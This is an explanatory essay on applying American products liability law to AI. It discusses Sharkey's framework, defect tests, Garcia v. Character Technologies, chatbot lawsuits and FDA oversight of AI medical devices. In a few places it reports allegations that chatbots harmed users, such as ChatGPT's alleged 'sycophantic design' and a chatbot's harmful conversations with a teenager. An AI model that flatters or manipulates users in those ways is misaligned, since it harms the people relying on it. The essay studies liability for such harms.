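# Catherine Sharkey's products liability framework for AI

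## The essay and the law it builds on

Products liability law holds makers and sellers liable for the harm a defective product causes. American courts developed it during the twentieth century for cars, bottled drinks, power tools and drugs. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Catherine Sharkey argues that it can also be applied to artificial intelligence. Sharkey holds a chair at New York University School of Law and writes on tort law and regulation. She also advises the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of American law influence judges, on its project on civil liability for AI, according to the Institute's *Catherine Sharkey Named 2026 Recipient of the Prosser Award* (2025). The essay, a short symposium piece of 21 pages, appeared in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review* in spring 2024.

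Sharkey argues that products liability is flexible enough to deal with AI systems that keep learning after release and whose output depends partly on what users type. She thinks it works best alongside a regulator, as it does for medical products, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a product before sale and injured patients may sue afterwards. Until regulators have worked out rules for AI, she wants lawsuits to play a larger role, both in pushing companies to take care and in revealing facts about risk. She still wants a regulator involved early, and she expects that good federal rules would eventually displace some of the lawsuits.

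### Negligence, strict liability and the kinds of defect

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States, state courts make most of it, case by case. The usual ground for a suit is negligence, which means the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove that the defendant was at fault.

*Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* illustrates the difference. Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when the fourth one burst in her hand and cut it deeply. She sued the bottling company for negligence but could not identify a specific careless act, and somebody at the restaurant had thrown the pieces away. Chief Justice Gibson (1944) still upheld the verdict in her favor. He reasoned that sound bottles do not ordinarily explode and that the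 industry had a nearly infallible way of testing them. A jury could therefore infer that the company had been negligent, even though it had produced evidence of considerable precautions.

Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but not the reasoning. In a separate opinion, he wrote that if juries could infer negligence whatever the evidence against it, courts were already imposing liability without negligence and might as well do so openly. Under his rule, which is strict liability, Escola would still have had to prove that the bottle was defective when it reached the market and that the defect injured her, but how carefully the company had worked would not matter.

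The definition of a defect depends on what went wrong. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law school casebook, gives the standard definitions. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a hairline crack in one bottle of a batch. The court compares the unit with the plan. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care, which makes this the part of products liability that is truly strict.

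A design defect is a fault in the plan, so every unit has it. If the company had specified glass too thin for the pressure, the court would have no sound bottle for comparison and would need another standard. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. A demanding version of this test requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger.

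Suppose thicker glass costs one cent more per bottle and lowers the chance of a $50,000 injury by one in a million. The expected saving is five cents ($50,000 × 1/1,000,000), so the thin bottle fails the risk-utility test. If the thicker glass cost ten cents more, the thin bottle would pass, and a waitress with a badly cut hand would lose her design claim. Negligence law has long made the same comparison. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a person is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < PL.

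The remaining kind of defect is the maker's failure to warn users about a risk that is not obvious. The court asks whether a reasonable warning would have reduced the danger, which again comes close to asking whether the maker behaved reasonably.

Whether a defect is classed as one of manufacturing or design can decide a case. In a case that CALI reproduces, the Supreme Court of Texas in 2007 set aside a $215,380 verdict against Ford over a pickup truck whose rear axle had come apart. The trial judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect requires a departure from Ford's specifications. Without that instruction, the jurors might have held Ford liable for the truck's design, and Texas law requires proof of a safer alternative design for such a claim.

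### From the automobile to the risk-utility test

Sharkey (2024) followed the essay in September with *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the legal website Lawfare that describes the history of this law as a series of responses to new technology. In the nineteenth century, a person injured by a product could generally sue only the party who had sold it to them. Lawyers call this restriction privity, and the automobile led to its end.

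Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916) rejected this argument for New York's highest court. He wrote that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car, and that precedents from the days of the stagecoach did not fit modern travel. He held that a manufacturer must take care if it knows that carelessness in making its product will probably endanger people, and that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again.

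The duty was still only one of reasonable care, and Buick lost because it had not inspected a wheel it had bought from another firm. The dissenting judge pointed out that this firm had supplied eighty thousand wheels and that none had proved defective before. Cardozo left open whether the maker of a component could also be liable. The same question now arises with foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which other companies build their products.

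Mass production prompted the next change, to strict liability. Traynor had already argued in *Escola* that factories had replaced handicrafts, that manufacturing processes were often secret, and that buyers no longer had the means or the skill to check a product for themselves. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, recounts how his view won. The California court adopted strict liability in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* in 1963, and two years later the American Law Institute endorsed it in section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under that section, a seller pays for the harm that an unreasonably dangerous defective product does, even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". Whether a product was unreasonably dangerous depended on what consumers expect. Almost every state adopted the section within a few years.

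The law then turned back toward fault, at least for designs. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, trace this change to a misunderstanding. The drafters of section 402A had been thinking almost entirely of manufacturing defects, such as cracked bottles. In the 1970s and 1980s, more and more plaintiffs sued over products that had worked as intended but still hurt someone. Many judges found they could decide these cases only by asking whether the design was reasonable, though they continued to call this strict liability.

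The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose volume on products liability appeared in 1998, replaced section 402A and gave each kind of defect its own standard. Manufacturing defects remained subject to strict liability, but for design defects the injured person had to show a reasonable alternative design. Twerski and Henderson, the volume's chief drafters, say they put Hand's idea of negligence into plain words but left the word "negligence" out of the rule because they did not want to go down as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability". They also wanted courts to compare a product with a safer version of itself, rather than decide whether a whole category of products does more harm than good. By their account, no American court has ever held a maker liable on that broader ground. If courts applied this approach to AI, they would consider whether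 a particular chatbot could have had a safer design, not whether chatbots in general do more harm than good.

Scholars disagree about how far courts have followed the 1998 volume. Sharkey writes that the alternative-design requirement has not been widely adopted. Twerski, who helped write the volume, counts a majority of jurisdictions as supporting it in *A Quarter Century After the Products Liability Restatement* (2025). Some of the disagreement may come from different ways of counting. In *An Essay on the Quieting of Products Liability Law* (2020), Twerski accepted that seventeen states let plaintiffs recover on consumer expectations, but argued that plaintiffs there present an alternative design in court anyway. Clune, who defends the consumer expectations test, finds that about half the states have dropped or restricted it. She objects that the risk-utility test brings back the hurdles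 of a negligence suit.

Most courts now judge product designs by some form of risk-utility test, which is closely related to negligence. No one in this dispute denies either point, and Sharkey herself calls the test "negligence-inflected".

This matters for AI because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice is usually running just as its developer built it, and every user gets the same underlying model. Most claims would therefore concern design or warnings, and a developer would rarely face strict liability in Traynor's sense. That should reassure people who fear that products liability would punish careful developers. It also narrows the difference between Sharkey's proposal and negligence suits, which she favors less. The two still differ in what the court examines. Sharkey stresses that in a products case, the court looks mainly at the AI product and how it might have been safer, rather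 than at the developer's practices, which outsiders often cannot see.

Sharkey is also confident that products liability law can cope with AI because it coped with the automobile and the assembly line. Judges have revised doctrine to suit new machines, sometimes making injured people's cases easier to prove and sometimes harder. Sharkey attributes the turn to risk-utility to the arrival of complex products that pose risks even when they are manufactured correctly, while Clune connects it with a political movement to limit tort suits. On either explanation, the change made some injured people's cases harder to prove. The history is good evidence that courts can fit AI into products liability, but weaker evidence that they will do so on terms that help the people AI harms.

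### Why Sharkey wrote the essay

Sharkey thought that legal scholars were focusing on the wrong questions about AI and liability. Most of the early debate concerned copyright and defamation, in which a chatbot invents damaging falsehoods about someone. Some scholars who did consider accidents held that AI was too new for existing law, because software that learns can injure someone after it has changed from the version the company released. Sharkey cites one such critic, the law professor Andrew Selbst, who wrote that society would probably need a new regulatory paradigm to compensate the victims of AI. His article was about negligence, so it doesn't quite fit her complaint that these critics gave up on products liability without seriously asking whether it could adapt. She points out that many of the risks of drugs also emerge only after they go on sale, and that the law has found ways to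 deal with this.

Her other prompt was a remark in the Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Nohemi Gonzalez, a student, was killed in the Islamic State attacks in Paris in 2015. Her family argued that YouTube, which Google owns, had recommended terrorist videos to its users. Google relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The Court did not decide whether that protection covers recommendations.

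At the hearing on February 21, 2023, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson asked Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, whether she knew of any place where a site could be liable for defamation merely for how it organizes content. According to the U.S. Supreme Court transcript, Blatt answered that defamation did not worry her. "I'm worried for a products liability claim," she said, giving the example of a parent who sues because a site's design choices got a child addicted.

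Sharkey calls this the most telling moment of the argument. The remark is revealing but weak evidence on its own, because Blatt was asking for broad immunity and had good reason to name the suits that might follow without it. She also mentioned negligence claims in the same answer. The court filings that Sharkey cites are better evidence. Of 186 federal complaints involving major social media platforms since 2016, plaintiffs had filed 179 in the twelve months before March 2023. Later that year, a federal court in California let some design claims against the platforms proceed, including claims about missing parental controls.

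Sharkey concedes in a footnote that products liability classically covers physical injury, not the harms that drew most attention at the symposium, such as damage to reputation.

When AI causes harm, Sharkey would put liability on the cheapest cost avoider, meaning the party that could have prevented or reduced the harm at the lowest cost. Regulators would then learn from the lawsuits about risks that nobody had found before release. Her main example is AI in medical devices. Companies that expect lawsuits also buy liability insurance, and an insurer that sees the risks of many customers has a reason to tell each of them how to avoid a claim.

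## How the framework decides who pays for harm done by AI

Suppose a forager photographs a mushroom and asks a chatbot what it is. The chatbot names an edible species, the forager eats the mushroom, and it turns out to be poisonous. Sharkey mentions a similar, actual incident in which an AI system put someone in the hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom. To recover under products liability, the forager would have to show that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the illness. The court would also have to decide whether the loss should fall on the company that trained the underlying model, any company that built an app on it, or the forager, who chose to eat the mushroom.

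### Is AI a product?

Courts have traditionally separated products from services. They were wary of imposing strict liability on doctors, accountants, architects and others who sell professional judgment. They have usually treated software as a service, and the 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property".

In the 2024 essay, Sharkey relies mainly on the FDA, which regulates medical software as a device and therefore as a product. By October 2023 the agency had authorized 692 devices that use AI, which shows that a regulator can treat software as a product without much trouble. A state judge doesn't have to do the same, because the FDA is applying a federal statute about what it may regulate, while the judge is applying state tort law. The FDA's approach also doesn't cover the forager's chatbot. None of the devices it had authorized by that October used generative AI,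 and a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot is not selling a medical device.

In her Lawfare article, Sharkey proposes a broader test, in which courts ask whether the reasons for products liability apply to a thing instead of whether it is tangible. The chief considerations are mass production and the risk of widespread harm. The proposal has some support in the 1998 Restatement, under which courts should consult the policies behind strict liability when the definition of a product gives no clear answer. Some judges have reasoned this way. A federal court in Hawaii held that scuba lessons were not a product because the operator marketed them to a small group of customers, not the general public. An Ohio court reached the same conclusion about a one-of-a-kind swimming pool, whose builder could not spread the cost of an accident over many sales. Under this test, ChatGPT looks like a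 product because every user gets the same underlying code, while an agent that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further) on one law firm's files looks more like a service.

A mushroom guide is a hard case for this test. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* became severely ill and sued the publisher. Other courts had already held that aeronautical charts were products, so a pilot's family could sue over a wrong one. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, nevertheless ruled for the publisher. It reasoned that a pilot uses a chart directly, like an instrument, whereas the mushroom guide was like a book on how to use a chart, and such a book is "pure thought and expression". The court remarked in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might count as a product, as the charts did.

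Sharkey finds the distinction between the chart and the encyclopedia hair-splitting, and asks which one a chatbot's answer is more like. That may depend on the conversation. If the forager uploads a photograph and gets back a name, the chatbot is working much like the chart, but if the forager asks how to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones and gets three paragraphs of advice, it is working like the encyclopedia. It would be odd for liability to depend on that difference.

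If mass production and widespread risk make something a product, the functional test also covers *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, which was mass-produced and could have poisoned many readers with one wrong entry. That would mean *Winter* was wrongly decided, as were the later cases in which courts rejected claims over travel guides, nursing textbooks and diet books. Sharkey might accept that result, but a judge who worries about free expression probably would not, and would want a further reason to treat chatbots differently from books.

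### What courts have decided

The social media cases gave courts their first large set of disputes over whether software is a product. A California state court rejected the products liability theory. It accepted that a platform's users share a common algorithm, but found that they do not experience the platform uniformly, and held that products liability presupposes "a static thing". In 2023, a federal court let some of the design claims proceed. It declined to classify whole platforms and instead asked whether each challenged feature was more like tangible property or more like ideas and expression. According to Sharkey, the features that qualified as products included parental controls, limits on screen time and barriers to deleting an account.

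Those disputes continue. In September 2026, the social media companies and a group of teenagers were preparing for another round of trials in the California state courts, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. A state appeals court refused to revive four school districts' claims, as Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports, but the districts had sued for negligence and nuisance, neither of which requires a product.

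In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court went further than the California judges and held that Lyft's app was a product. A Lyft driver had hit a pedestrian, who blamed the app for making drivers take their eyes off the road to answer its queries. Sharkey stresses the court's remark that Lyft was in the best position to control the risk, and suggests that courts could skip the product question and look for the cheapest cost avoider. This seems too hasty, because a surgeon is often the cheapest cost avoider in an operating room, and that doesn't make surgery a product.

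The fullest ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and celebrities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the app was a service. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

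Conway read *Brookes* more narrowly than Sharkey does. In Conway's view, the Lyft app counted as a product because the pedestrian's claim arose from a defect in the app and not from any idea or expression in it. She applied the same test to Character.AI, treating the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from its defects but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway treated these as design choices and reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of them. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

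The limit matters a great deal to the forager, who is complaining about what the chatbot said, because a false sentence about a mushroom looks like expression. To stay within Conway's holding, the forager would have to complain instead about a missing safeguard, such as one that stops the chatbot from declaring wild mushrooms edible. That may not be a different complaint, because a safeguard against bad advice works by changing what the chatbot says, whereas age checks are fairly easy to separate from the content of a conversation.

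No higher court reviewed the ruling. Conway refused in July 2025 to certify an early appeal, and the case settled before she reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes. AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant* dates the settlement, which also covered four related suits, to January 2026. Conway also did not consider Section 230, the statute at issue in *Gonzalez*, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* points out. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) nonetheless treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending design-centered analysis from social media to AI, but one trial judge's ruling on untested allegations is weak support for that claim. The law professor Eric Goldman was more cautious in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*,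 writing that early wins like this one will attract more suits but may give plaintiffs false hope.

More suits followed. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the California Superior Court ordered the coordination of a group of cases against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve cases and reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market with a "sycophantic design" and too few safety features. Coordination allows similar cases to be managed together, but it does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

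Other rulings and filings from 2026 also leave the question open. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a federal court's refusal to dismiss or pause the suit, but OpenAI's motion concerned an overlapping case in state court. In May, Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) summarizes Google's argument that a chatbot's outputs are dynamic and therefore not a suitable target for products liability, which echoes the California state court's "static thing" reasoning. The closest real parallel to the forager is a suit that Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reported in July. The pastor says that wrong medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he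 had a massive pulmonary embolism. He alleges a physical injury, but his complaint is about the content of the advice.

Legislators can settle product status more simply by defining it in a statute. In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Unless Congress passes it, whether AI systems count as products will depend on each state's law.

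The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, already includes software in the definition of a product, and its recitals name AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. But the drafters kept a version of the distinction between products and information in *Winter*. According to the recitals, information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book. European courts will still have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice about mushrooms is faulty software or wrong information.

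### Is it defective?

If the forager gets past this point, the claim will probably concern the chatbot's design, so most American courts would apply some form of the risk-utility test.

Suppose the developer could add a safeguard that stops the chatbot from calling any wild mushroom safe to eat and refers the user to a local expert. The safeguard would cost $2 million a year. Without it, the developer can expect 40 poisonings a year with an average loss of $100,000, or $4 million in total. The safeguard would prevent all of them. Because it costs less than the harm it would prevent, the design without it is defective.

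This calculation leaves out the correct answers that the safeguard would also block, and most people who ask about mushrooms get a correct answer. If 1.5 million users a year each lose an answer worth $2 to them, the safeguard costs another $3 million in lost benefits, which brings its full cost to $5 million. That exceeds the $4 million of harm it averts, so the design passes and the forager's claim fails, even though the forager is just as sick as before.

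The forager's lawyer should therefore look for a better safeguard. Perhaps the chatbot could refuse to answer only when an edible species has a poisonous lookalike. Suppose this also costs $2 million, prevents $3.5 million of harm, and costs users only $500,000 in lost answers. The total cost of $2.5 million is less than the harm prevented, so the original design is defective again. Much of a real trial would be argument over numbers like these. The developer would hold most of the evidence, because its records show how often people ask about mushrooms and what the chatbot tells them.

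The forager could also claim a failure to warn. A warning costs much less than a redesign. Conway let Garcia's warning claim proceed because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known of its dangers. But Conway also noted that, under Florida law, people who did not read a product's warning cannot claim that what it left out caused their injury. A forager who scrolled past a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes could therefore have trouble with this claim.

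### Who pays when users shape the output?

The concept of the cheapest cost avoider comes from Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and judge who argued that accident law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. It requires comparing the people who could have prevented the harm.

Suppose that 100,000 foragers a year intend to eat what they find, and that each could pay an expert $30 to check it first. The checks would cost $3 million and prevent the same poisonings as the original safeguard. If the safeguard costs only $2 million, the developer is the cheapest cost avoider and should pay. Once the lost answers bring the safeguard's cost to $5 million, the foragers can avoid the harm more cheaply, and placing liability on them means that they bear their own losses.

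Sharkey thinks courts can handle the interactive side of AI by treating users as people who add something to the product after sale. Her model is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries served on Navy ships fitted with pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work as intended. The manufacturers delivered much of this equipment as "bare metal", without asbestos, and the Navy added the asbestos later. Both men developed cancer and died. The makers of the asbestos had gone bankrupt and the Navy was apparently immune from suit, so the families sued the equipment manufacturers for negligently failing to warn.

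Six justices sided with the families. Justice Brett Kavanaugh cited Calabresi and reasoned that the equipment maker will often be in a better position to warn because it knows what the finished product will be, while a parts maker may know only that its part could end up in any number of products. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who dissented with two colleagues, also cited Calabresi, but argued that the maker of a product is generally the "least-cost" avoider of that product's risks, so whoever supplied the asbestos should warn about it. He worried that making others share the duty might oblige sellers of hot dog buns to warn about processed meat, and argued that it would weaken the supplier's incentive to warn.

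Sharkey takes comfort that the majority and dissent in *DeVries* used the same theory, and in her Lawfare article she expects it to make decisions more predictable. *DeVries* fits poorly with that expectation, because the nine justices applied the same theory to the same facts and split six to three over who the cheapest cost avoider was. A court applying the theory knows what to look for, but it still needs facts about who knew what and what each precaution would have cost.

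The opinion is also narrower than Sharkey suggests. She takes it to show that a manufacturer can be liable for what others later do with its product if it had reason to know they would do it. But the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a rule based on mere foreseeability. It held that a manufacturer must warn only if its product requires a part that is added later, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses, and it has no reason to believe that users will realize the danger. A product requires a part if, for example, the manufacturer directs users to add it or the product would be useless without it. The Court limited the rule to maritime law, where judges have traditionally shown special concern for sailors. It then sent the case back to the trial court without finding anyone liable.

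These conditions apply only partly to prompts. A chatbot requires a prompt in the sense that it is useless without one, but it does not require a dangerous prompt, whereas the Navy's turbines did require something like asbestos. The forager's photograph was harmless, and the danger came from the chatbot's answer. The forager therefore doesn't need to rely on *DeVries*, because the alleged defect is in the developer's own product.

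*DeVries* matters when a user supplies the danger, and in those cases it tends to help developers. Someone who tricks a chatbot into giving instructions for a crime is not using it as intended and knows that the result is dangerous. OpenAI has made a related argument in a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn.

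Sharkey's fine-tuning example fits the conditions no better. She tentatively suggests that the maker of an image generator might have a duty to warn or to build safeguards once it learns that users are fine-tuning its model on child sexual abuse material. But the model works without that material, making such images is not an intended use, and the people who do it know what they are doing, so warning them would be pointless. There is a good case for liability here, but it rests on design, because the developer could have released a model that was harder to misuse. *DeVries* did not involve a design claim. The analogy works better for an ordinary company that must fine-tune a developer's model before it can use it and has no way of knowing that fine-tuning weakens a safety feature.

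The model's supplier can also be responsible, which raises the question about component makers that Cardozo left open in *MacPherson*. In *Garcia*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had made a component of Character.AI. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Judge Conway wrote that Google would not be liable merely because the app's maker used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia had alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and supplied computing services the app needed to run. A company that only publishes a model for anyone to download would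 be harder to hold liable for integration, though it could still be liable if the model itself was defective.

### The black box and proof of causation

Sharkey argues that the cheapest cost avoider approach also bypasses the attribution problems raised by large AI models, which are called black boxes because nobody can fully trace how they arrive at a given output. A court can ask whether the user or the developer was better placed to prevent the harm, without having to assign each output to a single party.

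Sharkey is right that one kind of attribution is unnecessary. The forager does not have to show which training data produced the wrong name, or how much the angle of the photograph contributed. It is enough that the developer could have blocked the answer cheaply.

But the forager must still prove that the defect caused the illness, and finding the cheapest cost avoider does not prove that. Causation depends on whether the safeguard would have caught this mushroom and, if so, whether the forager would have eaten it anyway.

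These questions can defeat valid claims. Suppose a cheaper safeguard costs $1 million, takes nothing away from users, and catches 40 percent of dangerous misidentifications. It averts $1.6 million of the $4 million in expected harm, so a design without it is defective. But a plaintiff in a civil case must ordinarily show that the defect more likely than not caused the injury. If nobody can tell which errors the safeguard would have caught, each forager can show only a 40 percent chance that it would have helped, so they all lose. The developer then pays nothing for leaving out a safeguard it should have installed. Experts could rerun the conversation with the safeguard on, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time.

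*Garcia* does not show how a court would handle this. Conway had to accept the allegation that the app's design caused Sewell's death, and the parties settled before anyone had to prove it. The EU directive addresses the problem directly. A court must presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for injured people to prove and they can show that it is likely. The company may then try to rebut the presumption. The forager with a 40 percent chance might still not get the presumption, since a court could well refuse to call that likely.

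## How lawsuits are meant to inform regulators and insurers

Sharkey describes a feedback loop between tort liability and regulation. Someone injured by a product sues, and the suit produces evidence of a risk that nobody had identified before the product went on sale. The regulator then requires a warning, a redesign or a new standard, and that decision may displace later suits over the same risk.

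Sharkey uses prescription drugs as her model. The FDA requires three phases of clinical trials before it approves a drug, but the patients who later take it are far more numerous and varied than those in the trials. Sharkey cites research showing that Black patients remained underrepresented in drug trials despite an FDA plan to fix this. Some risks therefore appear only after approval. A manufacturer that discovers one can take the evidence to the FDA, which may add a warning. If the manufacturer withholds the evidence, Sharkey thinks injured patients should be able to sue. The rule is information-forcing because the threat of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to disclose the risks they find.

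Sharkey thinks the same arrangement would suit AI systems that keep learning after release. The comparison partly holds, since both drugs and AI systems show some of their effects only in wide use. But a drug's chemistry stays the same, so evidence from one patient's injury still applies to other patients years later, whereas an AI developer may have replaced the model long before a case ends. *Garcia*, for example, settled almost two years after Sewell Setzer's death. A regulator can use evidence about an old version to work out what kind of failure to look for, but not whether the current version has it.

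### Acting before the risks are clear

In 2023 Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, said that large language models had to be regulated, and that even the leading companies, which wanted regulation, had no good suggestions for how to do it. Sharkey thinks tort law should fill this gap during what she calls a transitional period. Courts can respond to harms one at a time, and regulators can write general rules once they know more.

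Sharkey's historical example is hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which energy companies pump fluid into shale at high pressure to release oil and gas. When the technique was new, nobody knew how much it would contaminate groundwater or harm people's health. She argues that regulators could hardly have written good rules then, and that hasty ones might have held back innovation. At the symposium where she presented the essay, the law professor Thomas Merrill contrasted the American approach, "try first, apologize later", with a European preference for regulating first. By his account, Europe didn't pursue fracking because of worries about its harms, while the United States went ahead and found that many of those harms never occurred.

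Merrill's comment supports waiting before writing detailed rules. It is weaker support for the feedback loop, because a technology can turn out safer than people feared without regulators learning anything from lawsuits. Sharkey gives no example of a fracking suit that led to a better rule. The American approach also looks good partly because of the outcome, and it would look much worse for a technology whose harms were severe and hard to reverse.

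Sharkey draws the opposite lesson about timing from 23andMe, which sold genetic tests directly to consumers. The company says it began talking to the FDA in 2008. The agency told it in 2010 that its tests were medical devices requiring approval, ordered it to stop marketing them in 2013, and authorized some of them in 2017. Meanwhile, 23andMe built a large private database of genetic information, which gave it an advantage over later entrants. Sharkey worries that AI companies could gain a similar advantage while regulators hesitate.

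The two examples are compatible if a regulator can get involved early without settling the rules early. But 23andMe's database was not the sort of harm that products liability deals with, since the company could gain its advantage without anyone being physically injured. The example therefore supports having a regulator but is little evidence of what lawsuits would add.

### How the FDA reviews AI devices

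The FDA has three main routes for reviewing a medical device before sale. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices, and the maker must submit evidence that the device is safe and effective. Under 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that the device is substantially similar to one already on the market. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk.

Sharkey's count of 692 authorized AI devices dates from October 2023. By September 5, 2026, the FDA's list had 1,614 entries, according to a tally by IntuitionLabs, and nearly all had come through the least demanding of the three authorization routes.

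| Route | What the FDA reviews | AI devices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similarity to an existing device | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo classification | A new kind of device with low to moderate risk | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | Evidence that a high-risk device is safe and effective | 21 | 1.3% |

The FDA still authorizes most AI medical devices through its 510(k) pathway. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports on a study which found that 1,376 of the 1,430 devices authorized through 2025 had taken this route. The totals are probably too low, because the FDA finds devices for its list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

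Generative AI was absent from the 2023 list but has since reached medical devices. In June 2026, UpDoc announced clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with patient-facing language models (McGuireWoods, 2026). The announcement probably refers to an insulin app that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in December 2025, although Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) notes that this was not certain. Patients talk to the app about their blood sugar, meals and symptoms, and it tells them how much insulin to take. The language model appears to handle only the conversation, while fixed rules set by the patient's doctor determine the dose. This design let UpDoc compare its product with an older dose calculator. The public summary lists no clinical testing.

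Software that changes after sale poses a problem for all three routes, because the FDA reviews a device at one moment. At first, the agency authorized only "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use. In April 2023 it proposed letting makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will make them, and what risks the changes carry. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission each time. UpDoc's plan, for example, does not allow changes to the dosing rules. The FDA issued guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024, and about a tenth of new AI clearances included one by 2025, according to IntuitionLabs.

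Sharkey considers these plans a sensible compromise but still too focused on review before sale. She wants the FDA to put more effort into monitoring devices in use. The agency has since moved some way in that direction. In a pilot program called TEMPO, selected devices skip certain premarket requirements while their makers collect real-world data through Medicare (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). One product already on sale under the pilot, Limbic's Unpacked, uses generative AI and has no FDA authorization yet. According to Innolitics, data from the product's use will support a later application.

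The broader rules for generative AI are still undecided. In August 2026 the FDA asked the public, in a discussion paper (FDA, 2026), how to assess generative AI medical devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Hundreds of comments had arrived by early November, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted developers to be responsible because, they said, developers were best equipped to evaluate their own tools. These groups have an obvious interest in that answer, but it is also close to Sharkey's idea of the cheapest cost avoider. Three years after Califf's remark, the transitional period Sharkey described has not ended even in medicine, where the regulator is unusually strong.

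### When federal review displaces a lawsuit

The last step of the loop depends on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. If a company persuades a court that federal law preempts a claim, it wins without a trial on whether its product was defective.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval preempts most products liability claims over a medical device. Sharkey points out that the Court relied on the text of the federal statute but also emphasized the rigor of the FDA's review. Premarket approval took the agency an average of 1,200 hours, compared with 20 hours for 510(k) clearance, which does not preempt such claims. Those averages come from her 2009 article and may not describe the review of AI devices today, but premarket approval still examines whether a device is safe, while 510(k) clearance mainly examines whether it resembles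 an older device.

Only 21 of the AI devices on the FDA's list had premarket approval, so nearly all of them remain open to suit under *Riegel*. At least for now, that helps lawsuits inform regulators and insurers.

Sharkey would make preemption depend more directly on what the FDA knew. Under her agency reference model, a court asks the agency what evidence it considered when it approved the product or acted on it later. A claim that raises new evidence of risk should proceed, but federal law should preempt one that only asks a jury to reweigh evidence the FDA has already weighed. A company that wants protection from lawsuits therefore has to disclose evidence of its product's risks to the FDA.

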